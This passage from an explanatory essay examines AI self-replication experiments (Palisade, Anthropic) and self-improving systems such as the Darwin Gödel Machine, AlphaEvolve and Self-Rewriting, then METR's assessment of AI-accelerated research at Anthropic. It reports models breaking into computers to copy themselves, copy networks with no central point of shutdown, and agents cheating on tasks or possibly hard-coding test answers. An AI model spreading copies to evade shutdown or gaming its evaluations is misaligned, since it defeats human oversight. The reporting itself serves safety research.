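| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| A smaller Qwen model | Itself | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 19% |

The 81% therefore measures skill at breaking into computers and setting up software there. That skill matters for security, but Claude did not copy itself. Among the models that did, the larger one had the lower success rate, so size alone does not explain the differences in success. In the most striking run, a Qwen model with 27 billion weights spread across computers in four countries after a single instruction. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it.

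Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, told The Guardian that the world was quickly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who had no part in the study, was less worried. He called such test environments "soft jelly", Futurism reported, because the researchers had deliberately left weaknesses for the models to find. He thought the result was probably a first for an AI model, but pointed out that malicious software has copied itself between computers for decades. Unlike older malware, a large model would be very hard to miss, because each new copy would move 100 gigabytes through a company's network.

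Smaller models would have less of that handicap, and Anthropic published an experiment with them on 12 October 2026. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps needed to spread across cheap household devices, such as television boxes and security cameras, but could not reliably complete the whole process. The larger Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests, from which Anthropic had removed some of the security measures. Anthropic projected that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

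This projection extends a trend from a simplified test to the open internet, which AISI had been careful not to do. Anthropic did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres either. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* adds that Anthropic expected such systems to spread slowly, partly because household devices have so little computing power that some stages could take days.

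An AI that copies itself slowly can still spread if people remove the copies even more slowly. Suppose each infected device infects another every five days. If owners clean their devices after four days on average, each device infects 0.8 others and the number of infected devices falls. If they take ten days, each infects two others and the number keeps growing. Household devices are worrying because many are badly secured and few people check them. The risk depends on how well people protect and repair ordinary equipment as well as on how capable the models are, which is why Anthropic called for stronger security.

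### What a copy adds

Copying matters in practice mainly because it makes a system harder to switch off. The Korea Times quotes Anthropic's warning that a network of copies would have "no centralized point to shut off". Even a model that is poor at most things by human standards could be a serious nuisance if it were good at spreading.

Many copies of a model can also do more work than one. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes the prospect of thousands or millions of AI researchers working in parallel. An AI company does not need a self-replicating model to get them, because its engineers can start as many copies as its chips will run. Copying a model does not add chips, so a runaway system would have to take or rent computers to gain the same advantage.

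In all these experiments, the AI made a running copy of an existing model. In Palisade's tests of GPT and Claude, that model was another company's. Researchers set the goal and decided what counted as success. Anthropic and AISI also chose which obstacles to leave out, so the scores depend on their choices as well as on the models.

A chain of copies fails Sunehag's test, because each copy can produce the next but is no better at making improvements. In the notation used earlier,

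W(n + 1) = W(n),

and the work needed for an improvement never falls. The rise in AISI's scores from under 5% to over 60% did not come from copying. Developers had trained better models in the meantime.

Pan and colleagues saw a hint of "self-improvement potential" in one trial. A model took about seven rounds to get a small checking program to work, but only two for a similar program later, because it could draw on the record of its earlier attempts. Its weights had not changed, so a copy started from the original files would have to learn how to do this again.

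Copying a system also does not widen the range of tasks it can do. Ten copies working separately might solve a problem that each has only a small chance of solving, provided someone can recognise the right answer. But even a thousand copies will fail if the problem is entirely beyond the model's ability, or if they all share the same mistaken idea about it.

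## Systems that change their own code, training software or weights, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, researchers built systems meant to improve themselves by changing part of their own code or weights, or part of the software that trains them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from the University of British Columbia and its partners, rewrites the agent code around a language model. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, has improved part of the software that trains the language models it runs on. In an experiment called Self-Rewriting, a language model edited its own weights directly.

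| System | What it changed | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, May 2025 | Its agent code | The language model's weights, and the rules for choosing which versions to develop |
| AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | Programs that people gave it, including a routine used to train Gemini | Its own search procedure |
| Self-Rewriting, November 2026 | A small part of its own weights | The agent code, and the model that did the editing |

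In all three cases people set the goal and supplied the tests that judged the result.

### The Gödel machine and the trouble with proof

The first of these systems is named after a much stricter design, the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. In his report, *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber says he was inspired by the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

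The machine starts with a list of axioms. They describe its hardware, its own code, whatever it knows about its surroundings, and a goal in the form of a quantity to maximise, such as expected future reward. One part of the program, the proof searcher, works systematically through possible proofs. The machine replaces its code only when it has proved, for some particular rewrite, that

expected reward from rewriting now > expected reward from searching further.

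The right-hand side accounts for any better rewrite the machine might find later. So if the axioms are true, a rewrite that passes is the best one overall, not merely better than the present code. Schmidhuber's short account in *2006* (2007) adds that this holds even for a rewrite that destroys the proof searcher.

Proving that a change is an improvement is feasible for small, self-contained pieces of code. If a program sorts a list by comparing every pair of items, a mathematician can prove that another routine gives the same result with fewer comparisons. But whether a new test-running tool would help a programming assistant depends on how a language model with billions of weights reacts to it and on what work users bring, and nobody knows how to write axioms for either. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a testing tool that suits one set-up may confuse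 the agent in another. Instead of requiring a proof, their system makes a change, tries the changed agent on programming tasks and looks at the score.

This makes self-modification practical but gives up the guarantee of a proof, which covers every case the axioms describe. A test covers only the tasks in it, and luck affects the score. An agent that would solve 40% of such tasks in the long run could easily score from 28% to 52% on a sample of 60, the number most of the promising agents in the experiment attempted.

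### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The experiment began with one deliberately simple agent, which combined the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing or overwriting whole files. The system kept an archive that started with only this agent, and added every later version that worked. It ran for 80 rounds and produced one new agent in each.

1. Ordinary software picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
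2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the records of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The strongest go on to a total of 200.
5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

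In the selection step, each agent receives the weight

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + c),

where a is the share of tasks it solved and c is the number of its working children. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and already has four children gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the software is slightly more likely to pick the weaker one. The reason for this generosity is that a useful change can lower the score at first. In the main run, the line of descent that led to the best agent included two versions that did worse than their parents.

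The main test was SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a problem by changing the project's code so that hidden tests pass. The original agent solved 20.0% of the problems, and the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The changes behind the rise were ones a competent engineer might have made. The file editor could now show selected lines and replace a single passage. New agent code rejected any attempt that altered only test files, or nothing at all, and tried again. Later versions made several attempts at a problem and had a language model choose the best. For comparison, the leading independently checked open-source agent designed by people solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same Claude model.

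The weights of the underlying model, Claude, stayed the same from round 1 to round 80, and all the improvement came from the agent code. Zhang and colleagues considered letting the system retrain its model, but left this to future work because of the cost and complexity.

Like many systems that try to raise a score, the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes did so without doing the task. On SWE-bench, o1 could see the hidden tests when it suggested improvements, so hard-coded answers might have ended up in an agent's code. Zhang and colleagues checked the records and code changes and found no sign of this.

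### How much the self-modification contributed

Zhang and colleagues switched off parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The Polyglot scores below come from a 50-task sample, on which the original agent scored 14.0%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
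| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the system made hardly any progress, because one bad change spoiled everything that followed.

The version in which the original agent makes all the changes provides the most direct evidence about recursion. Like the full system, it produces increasingly capable coding agents, but those agents never make the improvements themselves. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, nearly two-thirds of the full system's 30, so most of the rise did not require self-improvement in the strict sense. The remaining 11 points suggest that improved agents were better at improving agents, as Sunehag's test requires.

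The share of children that could still edit code is more direct evidence of this. It was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% when the original agent did all the work, so the full system needed about two attempts to produce a working child, instead of three. However, the share was also 32.5% in the version without an archive, although its agents did modify themselves. The advantage apparently depends on having good ancestors to choose from as well as on self-modification.

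Sunehag's test also requires the two versions to have the same resources, but here they had only the same number of rounds. The full system's run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the run with a fixed improver cost about $10,000. The full system therefore cost roughly $730 per percentage point gained, and the fixed-improver version $530. Later points are usually harder to gain, and the fixed-improver version's progress tapered off early, so spending another $12,000 on it might have achieved little. Still, a comparison at equal cost would have been fairer, especially since the better agents tended to be more expensive to run.

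The system could not alter the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the model that diagnosed failures, so those parts of the loop never improved.

The new agent code also worked with other language models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. An agent that had evolved on SWE-bench also doubled the original Polyglot score, to 28.9%. But the agent that had evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini gained only 1.3 and 1.2 points when switched to the two Claude models. Zhang and colleagues count this as further evidence that the improvements carry over, but such small gains seem to be weak evidence.

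All of these tests involve programming. The evolved agent became better at programming, including in languages it had not practised, but nobody tested it on any other kind of work. Zhang and colleagues chose programming because rewriting an agent is itself a programming task, so practice at one should help with the other. They acknowledge that this is an assumption.

### Later systems that rewrite agent code

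Several groups have since changed the parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine held fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by the overall performance of their descendants, because an agent that scores well may have poor offspring. Hyperagents go further by letting the system edit the procedure it uses to make modifications. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), this has brought gains in more than one field.

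Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of self-improvement research, covers two systems from the autumn of 2026. ELITE starts several improvements from the same parent, compares their code and merges the compatible ones, without running each version on a full set of tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a different test from the one above, its score rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% but took almost nine times as long. People made this large saving in the work needed for an improvement by inventing a better procedure.

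AIDE² is closer to a recursive system because its task is AI research. It edits its own code and tests the result on research problems, and any version that does well on hidden problems runs the next round. In an eight-day run, it found seven successive improvements to the way it searched, remembered and managed long texts. On new problems, including weather prediction, it matched or beat a research agent that engineers had tuned by hand. Its rate of cheating on one group of tasks also fell from 55% to 32%, although nothing in the process had rewarded honesty. Seven improvements in a row are impressive, but Huxiu does not report whether the seventh took less work than the first, so the run could have resembled either Project A or Project B.

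### AlphaEvolve and the software that trains Gemini

AlphaEvolve searches for better versions of programs that people give it. It does not rewrite itself, but it runs on Google's Gemini models, and one of the programs it improved helps to train them.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a user starts by supplying instructions, a first version of the program and an evaluator that scores each new version. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. In each round, it gives some of the better ones to a language model, which suggests changes. Software then compiles and runs the changed programs, and AlphaEvolve adds those that work and score well to the population. It also keeps some variety among the programs so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

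AutoML-Zero used the same kind of simulated evolution but made its changes at random. Because a language model is trained on a great deal of human code, far more of the changes it suggests are worth trying. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the model as the source of variation and the evaluator as the equivalent of natural selection.

Designing the evaluator takes considerable human effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, found that experts spent many months working out what they wanted to ask for. They had to discover hidden constraints and adjust the scoring until it led to valid solutions. People often learn what they need to measure only after seeing the first results.

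Some tasks are much easier to score, such as speeding up the software that trains a neural network. Training consists largely of multiplying large tables of numbers. A chip cannot hold a whole table in its fastest memory, so software divides the work into blocks, and some ways of dividing it are faster than others. An evaluator can time each one and check that the answer is still right. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a faster way to divide the work, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1%.

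AI had thus helped to speed up the making of AI, and for a company that spends heavily on training, 1% is well worth having. As a step towards runaway improvement it is very small. If every new generation of Gemini brought another saving of 1%, the training time after ten generations would be

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

of the original. A run that once took 100 days would take about 90. Halving the time would take 69 generations.

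That calculation assumes each saving is the same size. In a recursive process the savings might grow, because a better Gemini would find better routines. If each saving were a tenth larger than the one before (1%, then 1.1%, then 1.21% and so on), the run would take about 85 days after ten generations. The difference between 90 and 85 days would be hard to detect among the other changes a company makes to its models in that time.

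The savings could also shrink. If a routine accounts for 5% of the training time, even an infinitely fast version can save only 5%. After that, AlphaEvolve would have to find gains elsewhere in the software, where engineers or earlier searches may already have made the easy improvements.

The loop closes under Sunehag's first condition because a Gemini model contributed to a routine that trains Gemini models. The second condition is much harder to meet. Faster training lets Google finish the same model a little sooner, or train a slightly better one in the same time, but the speedup does not itself make a model better at suggesting programs. Successive training times of 100, 99 and 98 days would resemble the falling workloads that pass the test, but training is only part of the work. People also have to choose the next target and write an evaluator for it, and the faster routine makes neither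 job easier.

AlphaEvolve can handle a fairly wide range of problems. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists scheduling work in data centres and designing computer circuits among AlphaEvolve's applications, and mathematicians have used it on many open problems. This range comes from its general design, as it did with Google's AutoML, and the faster routine did not widen it. Each new kind of problem needs a new evaluator, so AlphaEvolve cannot handle problems for which nobody can write one.

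### Self-Rewriting

AlphaGo Zero and Absolute Zero also changed their own weights, but through ordinary training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) did not allow training. They gave the 27-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 language model access to its own weights as data, and it could change them only with code it wrote itself. The preprint appeared on 16 November 2026 and has not been peer reviewed.

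At the start of each session, the model received a report of its results on practice math problems. It could then write programs to inspect or replace its weights, and could run the edited version up to 20 times, either to compare its answers with the original's or to examine the network's internal activity. In the sessions with the best results, the researchers' software tested the finished edit once on problems the model could not see, and the model then decided whether to submit it.

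In all the reports, the model often reached the limit of 16,384 tokens per answer (a token is a word or part of one) before it finished. It sometimes got stuck, and in one case it repeated the same sentence 549 times. Most of the answers it finished were correct.

In one early session the model compared its internal state during answers that finished with its state during answers that did not. This state is a long list of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, which the model wrote as a list u of length 1. If W is a table of weights through which a layer produces its output, the model replaced it with

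W − 0.05 uuᵀW,

which weakens the layer's output by 5% along that direction and leaves the rest alone. If a layer produced the pair of numbers (3, 4) and u pointed along the first, the new output would be (2.85, 4). This edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. The best edit, from a later session, was even simpler. It added 0.5 to one setting in many of the layers, a setting that affects how quickly they forget earlier text. Accuracy rose to 63.8%.

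That is a gain of 6.6 points, measured with eight answers to every problem, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. The model may not have become better at mathematics, though, because an edit that helps it finish within the token limit can also raise its score. Fewer answers ran out of tokens after the edit, and the limit has a large effect on this model's accuracy. On one set of 256 practice problems, the unedited model was right 18.8% of the time with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 61.7% with 16,384.

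### Whether the gains added up

Each of the eight consecutive sessions in the preprint started from the original weights, according to a figure caption, so the gains did not accumulate. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports this correctly, but Huxiu describes eight rounds of continuous improvement. The preprint's abstract states that accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions.

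The model submitted an edit in only three of the eight sessions. In the other five it withdrew its edit, and nothing changed. Compared with the original model, the edit from session 1 gained 0.5 points, which could be chance, the edit from session 2 gained 4.0, and the edit from session 8 gained 6.6. Each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so accuracy ended at 63.8% instead of the roughly 68% it would have reached if the gains had added up. The claim that accuracy only rises refers to "the model in use", meaning the edited version submitted last, and it depends on the order of the sessions. If session 8 had come first, the edit from session 1 would have replaced a better one, and accuracy would have fallen from 63.8% to about 57.7%.

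The experiment consists of three separate sessions, each a single step from the same starting model. The edited model never did any editing itself, and Fan and colleagues list having it do so as something to try next. Nobody yet knows whether a model that is better at finishing its answers would also be better at rewriting its weights. By Sunehag's test, the experiment provides no evidence of recursive gain, although it could if the researchers had the model produced by each session do the editing in the next.

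Fan and colleagues also found that success depended on model size. The version with 2 billion weights described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights" and made no edit. The 4-billion version added random noise until it could solve nothing, then withdrew its changes. The 9-billion version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. However, each of these three had only one complete session on its own weights. The largest version had ten, and it also withdrew its edit in the first. The smaller models' failures look too basic to be bad luck, but so few sessions with one family of models cannot show how the ability will grow.

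### Repairing a damaged copy

In a second experiment, the researchers replaced eight rows of one table of weights in a copy of the model with random noise, and the copy then solved none of 200 problems. They told the model only that some of the copy's values were corrupt. The model looked for unusually large weights, found one 1,397 times the typical size in its table, and limited all the extreme values in that table and 19 others. The copy then solved 33.0% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Repairing only the damaged table, which the model had correctly identified, would have raised the score to 55.0%, so the precautionary changes to the other 19 tables lowered it.

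The repair also worked for images, although the model had tested it only on text. Accuracy on six sets of image problems rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, which was 83% of the undamaged model's level. This is the broadest effect in the study, but the repair only restored abilities that the noise had blocked. The damage was also easy to notice, because the researchers had to use very strong noise after weaker noise failed to disable the copy.

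An undamaged copy of the model did all the reasoning about how to repair the damaged one, so the preprint's comparison to a doctor who falls ill and treats herself is inaccurate.

### The MIT experiment and the lack of replication

Two weeks earlier, on 2 November, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT had published a blog post about a similar edit with a much larger effect. In their experiment, GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of a small model that often got stuck in loops. The Rio Times reports that Astra changed 0.016% of the weights and the small model's score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

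Astra repaired a weaker model and did not itself get better, so this was not self-improvement. The gain was larger than in Self-Rewriting, probably because the small model had been almost useless and one edit could largely fix the cause. Astra could not improve another small model, Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself. In both experiments, the successful edits mainly let a model finish answers it could already work out. It is still unknown whether a model can write new knowledge or skills into its weights this way.

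The Rio Times, whose article came from an automated newsroom, had found no independent replication of Self-Rewriting by 26 November. Others could repeat the experiment at little expense, since the model is free to download and each of the most successful sessions took a few hours on one chip. Fan and colleagues recommend that a person evaluate and approve every new version a model makes of itself.

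### What the research as a whole has established

The most careful recent summary is *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey by Hao Wu, Qingsong Wen and many co-authors, published as a preprint at the end of September. It concludes that AI systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing more of them. But the studies it reviews do not establish that self-improvement can continue without limit or that it reliably accelerates. The survey came out before Self-Rewriting, whose separate steps give no reason to revise that conclusion.

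The survey identifies the main obstacles as the quality of feedback, how changes interact, and independent checking. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) reach a similar view from theory in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They observe that most self-improving systems soon level off, and that even the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on outside tests. A language model that revises its answers using only its own judgment can make them worse. The researchers hypothesize that a system would need a much fuller description of its own workings before it could keep improving alone, but they do not claim to have proved this for language models.

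The cost of checking also limits how much a cleverer system can speed up self-improvement. Huxiu cites research in which verification made up between 74.8% and 93.6% of the total cost. If testing takes 90 hours of a 100-hour round, a system that thinks of improvements ten times as fast still needs 91 hours.

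## Anthropic, 2026: a company whose models help to build their successors

Anthropic uses its Claude models for much of the work of building the next Claude. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Self-Rewriting were experiments that each had one narrow goal and lasted a few hours or weeks, whereas people and Claude share nearly every part of Anthropic's research. This is closer than any earlier case to what Good imagined, but Claude's contribution is also the hardest to measure, because nobody can observe how far the company would have got in 2026 without it.

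Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's own account of this work, published in June 2026, acknowledges that no AI system can yet design and develop its successor alone. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes the passage in which Jack Clark imagines each version of Claude building the next "without human involvement".

### Who does which part of the work

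A new model begins with ideas about what might improve it, such as a different mix of training data or a new kind of practice problem. Someone writes code to test an idea, runs a small experiment and decides whether the result justifies a larger one. The ideas that pass these tests go into the full training run, which engineers have to keep running on a very large number of chips. All of this takes judgement about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up.

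By the spring of 2026, Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code and could carry out a well-specified experiment at least as well as a skilled person. It was much weaker at choosing goals. Its scores on Anthropic's measures of coding, experiments and judgement all rose quickly.

| Kind of work | Measure | Earlier | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80% |
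| Code | Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26%, six months before | 76% |
| Experiments | Average speed-up of a small training program | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times |
| Judgement | Better next step than a researcher who was about to go off course | 51%, November 2025 | 64% |

Merged code is code that engineers have accepted into the company's shared codebase. Anthropic's staff do not fully agree about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than human-written code in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026. Claude also reviews every proposed change. When the company ran this review on old code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website, claude.ai.

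Claude also helps when training goes wrong. After a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, where Anthropic would have expected a person to take two or three days.

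The 52-fold speed-up in the table comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while passing a set of correctness checks. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. But the starting code leaves much room for improvement, and Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up in real training. When Google used AlphaEvolve's routine to train Gemini, it reduced training time by about 1%.

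In a more ambitious test, a team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents, which proposed and ran all their own experiments, reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, and their work cost about $18,000. If the two researchers worked ordinary weeks, the agents had roughly ten times as many working hours. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells.

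The evidence on judgement is the weakest. Anthropic picked 129 moments from its researchers' working sessions with Claude when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's choice or the researcher's was better. Mythos Preview, the best model at the time, won 64% of these comparisons, but on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20%.

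If those percentages held generally, Claude would make the better choice more than half the time only if the researcher was heading for a detour at more than two-thirds of such moments. The rise from 51% to 64% is still informative, because every model was tested on the same 129 situations.

### The automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing the work under human supervision, and Claude did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings.

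A generous rater could still detect a real trend if it was equally generous in both months. Changes in the mix of work are a harder problem, because Claude makes some projects practical for the first time. One example is a set of more than 800 fixes for a class of software error, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Suppose a laboratory has 100 projects and Claude leads one of them. If the laboratory adds 34 small projects that it would otherwise have skipped, and Claude leads all of those, its share rises from 1% to 26% although people have handed over none of their existing work. Some of Anthropic's increase could have arisen this way, depending on how the index weights different pieces of work.

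Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data on automation. In his projection, which thezvi quotes, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first quarter of the work was. Anthropic's evidence on judgement gives some reason to doubt that.

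### Eight times the code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Coding is also only part of research. Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, half on coding and half on planning, reading results and talking to colleagues. If coding becomes eight times as fast, the project takes a little over 56 hours, so the researcher works 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into it, because its engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

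But researchers who can get code easily may choose projects that need more of it, so the gain could be larger than this example suggests. Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much larger. He is a researcher at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models and studies their risks. He assumed that each line of code was as useful as a line written before 2025, and no wordier. Under standard economic assumptions, all his models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output.

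A formula that economists often use for such problems, the Cobb-Douglas function, shows how an eightfold rise can shrink to a two- or threefold one:

research output = code^s × other work^(1 − s).

Here s, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the research depends on code. If the amount of code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^s, which is 2.8 when s is a half, 2 when it is a third and 1.7 when it is a quarter. If Claude's code were twice as wordy as a person's, the real rise in code would be fourfold, and output would only double even when s is a half.

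Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. He also says that Claude checked his mathematics but no other human did.

Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate. In March, 130 people from its research teams compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced on the same kinds of project without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic found this plausible but probably somewhat too high. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay that appeared just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times.

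People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of a 2025 METR experiment in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The programmers believed the tools had cut their working time by 20%, but the tools had lengthened it by 19%. Those tools are long out of date, so the experiment does not imply that Claude slows anyone down in 2026. There is little reason, however, to think people have become better at estimating.

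The wording of the question matters too. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, which can differ from how much time they saved. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in a few minutes that would have taken much longer by hand. The time saving looks enormous, but the researcher might never have bothered to build the display without AI. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about risk. It objected to the sample size, the questions' level of detail and the way Anthropic had framed them.

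### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a much more thorough attempt to measure the effect of AI on Anthropic's progress. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

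The assessors interviewed about 15 key staff. They also saw test results for unreleased models, internal surveys, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and records of the computing power used in training. They met frequently with two of the Anthropic researchers who knew most about the subject. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

For its main measurement, METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests on one scale so that researchers can compare models that did not all take the same tests. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

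METR's overall judgement was slightly more cautious. Most of the project staff thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. METR had not expected this result, because improvements usually get harder to find and a laboratory's progress depends heavily on growth in its computing power.

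A laboratory can also progress faster by increasing its training compute more quickly, which would not be evidence that AI was improving AI. METR was confident that faster compute growth had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute was still growing and still contributing to better models, but its growth had not sped up enough to explain the acceleration.

METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which is a smaller share of total progress. For the index that used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 19, the acceleration is the extra 9 points. If AI accounts for 80% of those, its extra contribution is about 7 points a year, a little under two-fifths of current progress, and the company would be gaining about 12 without it. METR considered this guess substantially uncertain, and thought that other causes had probably played a large part in the first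 months of the acceleration, in late 2025.

The staff METR interviewed described Claude mainly as an assistant. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people using the most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. These estimates came from informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, which METR regarded as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People had answered with little effort, and making individuals faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

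### How firm the estimate is

The factor of 1.9 depends on the earlier rate of progress as much as on the recent one. In the example above, if the normal pace had been 13.6 points a year instead of 10, the same 19 points would be only 1.4 times that pace. METR warned that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analysis choices, and was 1.4 when the analysis included models from every developer. METR suggested that this last figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Only the first explanation would make the acceleration at Anthropic less impressive.

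Much of the evidence comes from three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. thezvi thinks they rule out the view that Mythos Preview was a single large jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged, which he considers arguable from the released models alone. METR's estimate is also higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic gave in its documentation for another model, Haiku 5.5, because METR included the unreleased models.

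AECI measures performance on tasks with answers that can be checked. The previous cases give good reason to expect the fastest progress on such tasks, because laboratories can train models with the same kind of checking. A doubling on these tasks need not mean a doubling in the ability to choose a research problem or run a project for a year. METR was less certain about broader, less clearly specified work.

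The index can also understate progress. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that Model 2 scores only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on AECI, which he equates with about a month's progress. Yet Model 2 made a large advance on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. He suspects that Anthropic built it for internal research and did not work on its general skills. If so, a laboratory could speed up its own research considerably before the index rose much.

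METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic used its right to remove confidential information from the public version. METR was free to publish its main conclusions but not most of the evidence it had found most informative, so readers can see how it arrived at 1.9 much more easily than how it arrived at 80%. Even the researchers at METR and Anthropic, who had seen the withheld evidence, were unsure how to interpret it.

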